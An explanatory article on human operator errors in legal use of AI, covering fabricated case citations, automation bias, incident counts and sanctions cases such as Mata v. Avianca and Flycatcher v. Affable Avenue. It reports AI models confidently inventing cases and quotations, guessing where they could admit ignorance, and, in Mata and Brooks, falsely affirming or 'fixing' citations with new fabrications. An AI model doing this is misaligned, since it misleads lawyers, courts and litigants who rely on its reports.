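# Human operator errors in running and supervising AI systems in courts and legal practice

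## What is an operator error when lawyers and courts use AI?

An operator error occurs when someone using or supervising an AI system departs from what a competent person in the same role should have done. It is distinct from a mistake made by the software. Lawyers, judges and court staff use AI to find cases, draft filings and rulings, sort documents in lawsuits, and estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Their operator errors include typing in the wrong criminal record, leaving a setting wrong, and signing a brief without opening the cases it cites.

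The errors that reach the news mostly involve citations to court decisions that never existed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 court filings with such citations. Errors with older statistical tools, such as a miscounted conviction or a badly chosen search setting, draw less attention.

### Four kinds of tool

General chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the ones before. Some chatbots can search the web first. Without a search, the answer comes entirely from patterns the model learned in training.

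Retrieval-based research tools combine the same kind of model with a legal database. As Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?*, the software first picks out documents that seem to match the question, then gives their text to the model, which writes an answer using both the question and the documents. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, both of which they tested, work this way.

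Technology-assisted review does a narrower job. In a big lawsuit, each side may have to search large numbers of emails for the ones it must hand over. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and the software works out which features go with each label, then ranks the unread documents. The software writes no prose, so it cannot invent a case, but if a lawyer marks the sample badly, it can repeat those mistakes across the whole collection.

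A risk score is a number computed from a person's record and circumstances. COMPAS, a well-known American example, rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) reports that COMPAS uses 137 variables and cites research that reached similar accuracy with only age and past convictions. Accurate data entry matters a great deal for such scores, because the software can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong score if the record is wrong.

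### Why a model cites a case that does not exist

An American case citation has a rigid form. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" points to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, page 1339, and a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. A language model learns that form easily because millions of examples share it, but no pattern predicts which case is on page 1339.

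In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse such arbitrary facts, using birthdays as their example. They prove that a freshly trained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. The model makes many such mistakes when the facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Case law is plausibly similar, because most decisions are rarely quoted, apart from a few landmark ones.

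A model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and testing discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points more than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

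How often this produces a fabricated citation depends on the model and the request. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models have come out since, but the rise is a reason not to assume the problem will fade by itself. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time when asked to supply authorities without a database. That test is harder because the model has to recover particular authorities instead of choosing its own, and a concrete answer also counts as misleading if it overlaps little with the expected authorities.

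A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. These errors can far outnumber fabricated citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that 1.6% of 5,140 citations pointed to legal provisions that do not exist, while 45.2% pointed to real provisions that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right.

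According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), database lookups and retrieval have made invented cases less frequent, but whether a real case supports the argument still has to be checked separately. Magesh and colleagues found false statements, or false claims that a source supported a statement, in 17% to 33% of answers from the commercial tools they tested in 2024. One answer from Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled two years earlier. Those products have since changed, so the percentages are out of date, but this kind of error is still worth knowing about because a lawyer who only confirmed that *Casey* exists would have missed it.

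### The chain of steps and the people on it

"Operator error" usually means a lapse by anyone who configures, operates or supervises an AI tool. The configurer chooses, sets up or adapts the tool, including its settings, scoring rules and access rights. The operator enters the data or prompts and takes the output. The supervisor, who may be the signing lawyer, a partner or a judge, is responsible for the operator's work. These people have several chances to introduce or stop an error between the tool's purchase and a court's decision.

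| Step | Who acts | What a competent person does | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and configuring | Configurer | Finds out what the tool covers and tests its settings | Buying a research tool that lacks the relevant court's cases |
| Entering data or a prompt | Operator | Enters complete facts and asks a neutral question | Typing in another person's record |
| Reading and checking | Operator, then supervisor | Opens every cited source; queries a surprising score | Asking a chatbot whether its own case is real |
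| Signing or deciding | Supervisor | Makes sure that someone did the checking | Assuming that a colleague did |

In legal research, the third step is cite-checking, which means opening each source to confirm that it exists, is quoted accurately and supports the point. In a large firm, a different person might handle each of the four steps, but someone representing themselves has to handle them all.

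AI tools sometimes suggest citations that nobody requested. In the English case *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the claimant's legal representative explained that two fictitious authorities came from a research function in his office software, LEAP, which suggests case law automatically. Signing, the last step, also went wrong, because the signature above his printed name was not his.

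### Human error and its neighbours

The definition depends on the word "competent", and judges have been clarifying what it requires. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas fined a group of patent lawyers a combined $12,000 over a filing in which only one of them had used AI. The judge held the other signers responsible too, because any "reasonably competent attorney" should know the publicised risks, according to The Law Reporters' *AI-generated 'Hallucinations' in Patent Case* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *LNU v. Blanche*. It said that confirming a case is real and roughly on topic is not enough, and that a competent attorney "must also read and reason", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

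The standard also changes as the risks become common knowledge. In early 2023, a lawyer could say with some plausibility that nobody had warned him about chatbots. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that by February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, would not accept that excuse after years of news stories, training sessions and judicial warnings.

In a model fault, by contrast, the tool gives wrong output to someone who used it properly. Many incidents involve both kinds of error. For invented cases, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) rightly holds the machine responsible for the fabrication and the lawyer responsible for filing it. Either error can also occur alone. A clerk who enters someone else's convictions into a risk tool commits an operator error even if the tool works perfectly. If a lawyer catches an invented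 case before filing, there is a model fault but no operator error.

A design fault lies in how the maker built the product. An example would be an interface that prints the software's own summary in the same typeface as the judge's words, with nothing to tell them apart. Deliberate deceit means presenting material as true while knowing it is false. In practice it is hard to tell from error, because someone who carefully avoids finding out whether material is false can look much like someone who forgot to check.

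A lawyer might buy a research tool because its vendor promises accuracy, file a brief without opening the cases, and then learn that two of them are false. Vendors have made such promises. Magesh and colleagues quote LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* claims accuracy "exceeding 95%" for its CoCounsel Legal product.

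The lawyer still made an operator error, though a more forgivable one. If the 95% figure is true, applies to each citation, and errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one. The LexisNexis promise is also narrower than it sounds, because a link can lead to a real judgment that does not support the sentence citing it. EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* describes a brief in which the court found three quotations that appeared nowhere in the genuine authorities cited for them. An attorney said that a staff member had used CoCounsel for the first draft.

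A vendor who makes a false promise about a tool shares the blame with the lawyer, and so does the configurer who relied on that promise and bought the tool without testing it. The promise would excuse the lawyer completely only if competent checking would also have missed the error. For example, if the tool displayed an invented judgment as an ordinary database record, and the lawyer opened it and read it through, the fault would be in the tool's design.

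In the nearest real case, from Canada, counsel in an immigration matter relied "in good faith" on Visto.ai and verified nothing. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* describes Visto.ai as a research tool made specifically for immigration and refugee lawyers. Associate Judge Catharine Moore (2025) ordered him to pay 100 Canadian dollars in costs personally. Her order mentions no claim of accuracy by the vendor, so the case is more about trust in a specialist product than trust in a promise. She accepted much of what he offered in mitigation, and he had worked unpaid. His good faith reduced the penalty, but he had still made an error. She was most troubled that he failed to declare his use of AI, which he admitted only after four directions from the court.

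### Automation bias, precision and recall

Automation bias partly explains why a trained lawyer would skip a check that takes a few minutes. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough independent checking. Gultekin-Várkonyi quotes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, which uses the term for the risk of people "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system.

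The bias can lead a person to act on wrong output or to miss something the tool did not flag. Gultekin-Várkonyi gives a Turkish example of the first, taken from a LinkedIn post, in which an enforcement office preferred ChatGPT's rent calculation to undisputed documents. An example of the second is a reviewer who hands over a confidential email that the software had marked as harmless. The second form is harder to notice because there is no wrong answer on the screen to question.

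Restrepo and colleagues add that a run of correct output increases the risk, because a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs sound relaxes before reaching the bad one. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from a simulated brief and a much simplified model of the software, not from observing lawyers at work.

Precision and recall show how much room a flagging tool leaves for each form of error. In a brief with 50 citations, 10 of them false, a checking program might flag 12, of which 8 are false. Its precision, the share of flagged citations that are false, is then 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of false citations that it flagged, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A lawyer who relies entirely on the program will remove the four good citations it flagged and file the two false ones it missed. The missed citations are usually more serious for a court, so a vendor that advertises only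 precision omits the more important measure.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case of invented citations began with a small injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. In his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel described the response by Mata's lawyers, which went wrong at every step.

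The firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, and its subscription to Fastcase, a research service, gave it limited access to federal cases. When Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, ran into that limit, he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for something "like a super search engine". In the terms of the chain, the firm had configured its research tools badly for a federal case, and Schwartz, the operator, compensated with a tool he did not understand.

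Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit, without asking whether it had. He then asked for supporting cases, then more cases, and ChatGPT produced them. He never had the full text of any of these decisions. He looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to reach. His testimony left unclear whether he searched before the brief or before a later affidavit, but in either case he did not disclose that he had failed to find it.

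Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar. He opened none of the cases and asked Schwartz nothing about the research, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. LoDuca was the supervisor here, and his lapse had little to do with AI, since a lawyer who knew nothing about ChatGPT would have found the problem by trying to read *Varghese*.

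Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by writing that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, attaching text generated by ChatGPT as excerpts from the decisions. Even a quick reading would have shown that something was wrong, because *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man about an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the answer that it was. He gave the court inconsistent accounts of when and why he had asked. Neither lawyer admitted the source of the cases until 25 May.

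By then the error had become deceit, and Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. But he also found fault with the original filing. Because he had raised the sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it partly because LoDuca had signed the filing on 1 March without making any inquiry, whereas an inadequate check might have counted as an ordinary mistake.

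Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata, and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion, enclosing his order. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and he awarded none.

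## How often does unchecked AI text reach a court, and who files it?

Nobody knows what share of court filings contain unchecked AI text, because researchers can only count the cases in which a court noticed a problem and wrote about it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known count. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

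### Charlotin's database

Charlotin lists a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI tool made up. He also lists, as an exception, some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but the court never confirmed it. An entry may cover one invented case or half a dozen, and many entries record only a warning.

More than half of the entries date from 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 in October, including 1,264 from that year. The quarterly figures in Robert's article add up to 1,390 for 2026 by late November, which leaves about 944 for all earlier years. The quarterly count fell during 2026, though, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter.

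Some of that drop may disappear, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. His database held 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and it now lists about a third more for the same period. The count for the third quarter of 2026 should need a smaller correction, because the quarter had been over for nearly eight weeks when Robert's article appeared, but a 16% increase would bring it level with the second quarter's.

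About two-thirds of the entries (1,492 of 2,184 on 12 October 2026) come from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. In June, when the total was around 1,600, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 173 entries from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so the ranking partly reflects how easy each country's rulings are to find.

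Vaquill also downloaded the database and sorted the American entries by who had filed the faulty document. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 entries and lawyers for 587. There were 4 lawyer entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Those yearly figures add up to 586, and one undated row in the file would explain the difference.

Other counts from the same database fit that curve reasonably well. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found 114 cases involving American lawyers in October 2025. The Fifth Circuit cited 239 in February 2026. eDiscovery Today sorted the database in March and counted slightly more than 250, as reported in *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

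The jump from 14 to 207 may overstate the increase, because Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and may have missed more of the earlier decisions, which he had to find retrospectively. However, a Canadian search that covered 2024 and 2025 in the same way found a similar jump, so the date he began counting is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

### The Canadian and British counts

Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a cited authority. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions came from 2024, 80 from 2025, and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026.

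The count of 211 is a minimum, because in 54 of the decisions the court did not identify the false citations. The headline also overstates the link to AI, since courts found or presumed that AI had produced the false citations in 82 decisions but left the source open in the other 29. Zheng is building a citation-checking tool and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the decisions are public and anyone can recount them.

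Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the same project had recorded 230 decisions involving non-existent cases by 4 November 2026. The project has added about 3.5 decisions a week since March, up from 2.4 a week at the start of the year, though some may be older decisions that were found late. Still, the Canadian figures do not show the decline seen in Charlotin's worldwide figures.

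In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026. His collection is broader than Charlotin's. Lee explains in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against many government decisions, accounts for another 21%.

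### Who files the faulty documents

Self-represented litigants are the largest group in all three countries. They make up 59% of Charlotin's American entries, 64% of Lee's British ones and 83% of the Canadian decisions, up from 78% in March. According to Zheng, people turn to chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer, and they see no sign in a neatly formatted list of cases that some may not exist.

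These shares look high compared with how often people go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented cases made up 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding those brought by prisoners, compared with a long-run average of 11%. Charlotin's American entries also include state courts, criminal cases and prisoners, so the comparison is rough. A self-represented person's errors could also be easier to catch, because a represented opponent has a reason to look up the cases they cite and usually has a paid database to do it with. Lee rightly warns that his percentages describe a collection and do not establish that one group makes more errors than another.

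*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* gives the most detail about the lawyers. Pfefferkorn read the court orders in her 114 cases, which run from June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 90% were solo practices (65) or had between 2 and 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defence in 31%.

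The 90% figure doesn't establish that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she does not compare her sample with the share of court work that such firms do. She attributes the figure to these lawyers' heavy caseloads and limited support, which is plausible and consistent with her data. Five lawyers were involved in more than one case, and courts called out one of them in four cases within 30 days.

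Courts seldom learn which tool a lawyer used. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger count, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of them mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Anthropic's Claude, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. ChatGPT may lead only because more lawyers use it. Since specialist products also appear in these entries, a firm that bans ChatGPT but permits a specialist product has not solved the problem.

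### What the counts cannot show

*In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons why an error may never be counted. Many errors go unnoticed. Judges notice others but don't mention them in a decision. And most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

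One of Charlotin's entries shows how a court can miss errors in a filing. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case in Kansas, the judge warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI without establishing whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a reference checker he had built, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

The attention of judges and lawyers also changes over time. After three years of publicity, they may look up citations they would once have trusted, which would raise the count even if filings were no worse. Judges may also tire of writing about the problem and ignore bad citations, which would lower the count. Charlotin relies partly on referrals, which may also follow publicity. He told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in the database's first six months and that things have since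 become easier.

Not every false citation is AI-generated. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009. According to Vaquill, the database marks the AI tool only as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 entries for American lawyers.

The biggest gap is the total number of filings that people prepared with AI. Without it, a count of errors can't show whether the error rate is rising or falling, because the two can move in opposite directions. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

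| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Filings with a false citation | 500 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Share of those that a court notices and writes about | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Entries in the database | 100 | 200 | 120 |

The bottom row is misleading on its own. Between the first and second years, the entries double even though the error rate per filing falls by more than half. In the third year, the entries drop by 40% even though courts receive 50% more bad filings.

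*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the software company Clio, reports one documented error for every 41,000 American cases, based on about 40 million cases filed since January 2023. Clio acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher. A larger problem is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, so the figure greatly understates the error rate for AI-assisted work.

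Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, comes closer to an answer for self-represented plaintiffs in federal court. He measured stylistic signs of AI drafting in their complaints, excluding those on standard forms, and set his threshold using complaints from before chatbots were widespread. Above that baseline, 13.9% of the later complaints looked AI-written. These also contained more citations than the others, so there was more to check.

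*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) counts 41,377 self-represented cases, excluding those filed by prisoners, in 89 federal districts in fiscal 2025. That is 62% more than in 2019, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. If just half of the 41,377 began with a complaint not written on a form, Cohen-Sasson's share would imply about 2,900 AI-drafted complaints that year. Charlotin lists 885 American entries for self-represented litigants across all courts since 2023. Many AI-drafted complaints may be accurate, and these two figures cannot separate those from complaints with errors that nobody caught.

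A study of biomedical papers shows what a proper measurement would require. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked the references in 2.47 million papers against four databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The team could calculate a rate because it checked every paper in an open archive, whether or not anyone had complained.

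Topaz's team also found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. A database of publishers' corrections, the nearest equivalent to Charlotin's, would have contained about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Courts probably catch a larger share, because the opposing side in a lawsuit gains from finding errors, but how much larger is unknown.

### Are better models removing the problem?

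Charlotin attributes most of the decline in 2026 to improved models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He offers his own reference checker, so he would have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues at Princeton is the best direct test of the models. When ChatGPT was asked for documents like those that courts had flagged, its rate of fabricated citations fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 but rose again, to 6.57%, with GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 and the best 2024 version were equally accurate, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

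The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. The researchers did not count real cases cited for points they do not support, so the percentages are a lower limit on the errors.

Newer models also put more citations into each document, which can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being fabricated and errors are independent, a brief with 10 citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a brief with 30 has a 31% chance. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that other decisions had cited more than 500 times, whereas the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105 times. A lawyer is less likely to know a less-cited case already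 and so has more reason to open it.

In October 2026 Demir tested several models newer than GPT-5.1, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Demir gave each model a passage that cited a case and asked it to choose the case's holding from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had removed the right answer and added the option "none of these". The six text-generating models still chose wrong answers to these questions, at rates ranging from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

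That tests whether a model will guess, which is the tendency behind invented citations, but not how often a model invents a case when drafting. Demir also used inexpensive models on low reasoning settings. The result does show that some current products still guess.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, that repeated old prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited a source that did not exist. Invented legal citations could well become rare too, though perhaps more slowly because commercial databases keep much American case law behind a subscription.

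The rate of fabricated references in published medical papers was still rising in early 2026. Topaz thinks the likely cause is wider use of language models, including older ones. Courts face the same problem, because litigants who use free or outdated chatbots don't benefit from the better models that other people pay for.

For retrieval-based tools, the main measurement is still the dated range of 17% to 33% from Magesh and colleagues. This range isn't comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT is safer than a legal research product. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers and counted real sources that did not support the claim as errors, while the Princeton team scored single citations and ignored that kind of error. Demir cites an earlier test in which general-purpose models were wrong at least 58% of the time on legal questions.

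LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the CoCounsel draft with three false quotations apparently dates from after August 2025. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that errors continued after the version Magesh and colleagues tested. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines where such errors start. The search may retrieve the wrong documents, or the model may misread the right ones, so a better model can fix only part of the problem.

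Misdescribed cases already account for many of the errors courts find. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites from Charlotin's database, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a separate breakdown of 3,609 individual errors: 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescribed cases are harder to spot than invented ones. If better models mainly replace invented cases with misdescribed ones, courts will notice fewer errors, and Charlotin's count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

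## How do invented citations get past the lawyers who sign?

Many of the lawyers whom judges sanctioned in 2025 and 2026 had relied on some kind of check. One ran his brief through AI programs three times. At a firm of about 440 lawyers, four partners were involved in a motion that cited a case that did not exist.

Court orders are the best record of why such checks fail, since a judge can ask the lawyers directly who opened each cited case. But the orders are not a fair sample, because judges write at length about the worst conduct. The lawyers also have an interest in making their work sound careful.

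### Using AI to check AI

Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner in New York, represented Affable Avenue, one of many businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over trademarks. In June 2025 he asked a federal court to dismiss the claims. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist and that he had attributed invented quotations to real cases.

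Feldman had given up his subscription to Casetext, a research service, after Thomson Reuters bought it and made it part of Westlaw at a price he found prohibitive. He told Failla that he found cases through Google and then reviewed his work with AI three times. He ran some arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, then used a cite checker called Paxton AI, then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he had no time to go.

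Feldman suggested that one of the reviews had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Judge Failla did not believe him, and found that AI had generated the false citations and that he had failed to verify them. On either account, the reviews did not keep the false citations out of the filing. Feldman knew of their main weakness. Three days after filing, he wrote to another lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations and did not flag the inaccuracies".

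Repeating a check adds little if it misses the same errors each time. If the three reviews had each caught 80% of the false citations, and their misses were independent, only 0.8% would have survived all three. The brief would have had to start with about 1,750 false citations for 14 to remain. So if the reviews happened as he described, the programs probably weren't looking the cases up, or they missed the same errors, or he ignored what they flagged.

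Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors and emailed Feldman a list two days after the filing. Feldman asked MacMull to "run" his corrected draft, which MacMull took as a request to cite-check it. Feldman also told MacMull, falsely, that he had already informed the court. In his written explanation to Failla, Feldman then attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a quotation that came from an article about the case. In August he submitted a reply brief citing another invented case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, although the correct *Himmelstein* case appeared in the pages of his opponent's brief that he was answering.

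Failla concluded that he had acted in bad faith, because he either knew the citations were bad or deliberately avoided finding out. She entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments, and she left the amount of damages for later.

In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs for MacMull's work, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman had limited means. That reduction implies that MacMull worked about 73 hours at his rate of $575 an hour, including time spent applying for the money. Eslinger's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026) reports that Feldman had given the lawyers "the runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

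False quotations can also reach a court after a human check has caught earlier ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the May 2026 order in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a federal case in Louisiana. Wilkins, a plaintiff's lawyer, had Anthropic's Claude write a brief, and a law clerk reviewing the draft found invented quotations. Wilkins pointed out the errors to Claude, had it correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. That version contained more inventions. The judge praised his candour but fined him $1,000, finding it "difficult to fathom" that he had trusted Claude to fix the errors.

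Wilkins filed a different version from the one the clerk had checked. Any rewriting after a check can introduce new errors, and the risk is high when the program that invented a quotation also writes its replacement. Unless the program can open the judgment, it has no more information about the judge's actual words than it had the first time. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will do the final check of every citation and quotation.

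### Reviewers who rely on one another

In January 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $24 million to the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint in an apartment owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Its motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, an invented decision that supposedly allowed evidence of other sources of contamination. In his December 2025 sanctions order, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), Judge Thomas Cushing explained how the citation got into the motion.

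Danielle Malaty, a partner, researched and drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT. She knew it could "hallucinate" but said she hadn't realised this included making up whole cases. She had also written about the risks of accepting AI output without checking it. She sent her drafts to another partner, Daniel Woods, and expected them to pass through several layers of review.

William O'Connell, who helped lead the firm's appeals practice, ran the team preparing the motion. Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, relied on O'Connell's expertise and gave the draft a "final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy. He told Cushing that nobody expected him to cite-check more than 58 cases, and that the firm's ban on AI gave him no reason to suspect an invented case. His assistant filed the motion using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

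Malaty thought the reviewers would catch mistakes, and Mason thought the drafters would not make this kind of mistake. Adding reviewers can make things worse if each one relaxes because of the others. As a made-up example, suppose a lone reviewer opens the cited cases 90% of the time, while three reviewers who expect each other to do it each open them only 30% of the time. If their lapses are independent, the chance that at least one of the three opens the cases is 66%. Real lapses are probably linked, which would lower the chance further.

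Cushing took seriously the argument that a lead lawyer can't realistically read every case his partners cite, but held that a reasonable inquiry meant at least reading *Mack*. The case was new, favourable, and directly on the trial's main evidence dispute, an issue on which Mason admitted he "kept losing". This seems a sensible standard for a busy supervisor, because a helpful case that turns up only after the trial is the one most worth reading.

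The firm failed again after the families' lawyer reported on 20 May 2025 that he could not find *Mack*. The judge questioned the firm's lawyers 58 days later, and Mason insisted three times that only one case was at issue. The families' lawyer then identified 14 places where the motion misrepresented its authorities. For example, the motion claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut in damages in *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, when that court had refused to reduce a $12 million verdict. He also found errors in two earlier motions, including a second non-existent case.

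The firm attributed only the two non-existent cases to AI and did not explain the other errors. Some of those may have been ordinary human mistakes, which the missing check would also have caught.

The families' lawyer spent 59.5 hours exposing the errors, and Cushing valued that time at $1,000 an hour. He ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500. He did not sanction Malaty, partly because the Illinois rule covers only the person who signs. She had already lost her job. A day before the July hearing, another judge had fined her $10 for similar errors in a different case, where she also agreed to pay the other side's fees.

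The housing authority may have lost the most. The judge struck out its arguments about other sources of lead and the size of the damages, which were part of its attempt to escape a $24 million verdict. Nobody can know whether those arguments would have succeeded. The families had to wait weeks or months longer for a final judgment.

### Trust in a professional tool

In the criminal appeal *United States v. Farris* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2026), a brief that began as a CoCounsel draft contained three false quotations. The first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

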